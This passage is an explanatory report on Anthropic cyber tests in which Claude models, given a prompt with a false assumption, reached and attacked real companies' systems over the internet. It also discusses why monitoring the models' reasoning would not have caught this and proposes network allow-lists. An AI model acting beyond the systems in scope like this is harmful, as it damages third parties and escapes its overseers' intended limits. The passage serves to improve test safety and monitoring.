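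These descriptions rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which is evidence of what they believed but not proof. They also come from the company responsible for the tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) gives the same dates and number of runs, but attributes them to Anthropic. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

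The people running the tests and, initially, the models held the same false assumption, which was also in the prompt. A monitor that compared the models' beliefs with the test specification would have found no disagreement. Checking the network could have revealed the error, and would have required a record of connections leaving the test environment but no unusual vocabulary. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

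The Opus 4.7 runs also show why the choice of facts matters. Opus 4.7 could accept that a system was real without accepting that it was outside the exercise. The prompt set no limits on where to search, and Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have used the internet if it had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

A monitor for such tests should therefore allow connections only to a list of permitted systems, whatever the model believes about the others. Similarly, when a company tests an invoice agent with a simulated bank, software outside the agent should check before each payment that the request is going to the simulated bank, because a wrong address in the test settings could cause the agent to send real money.
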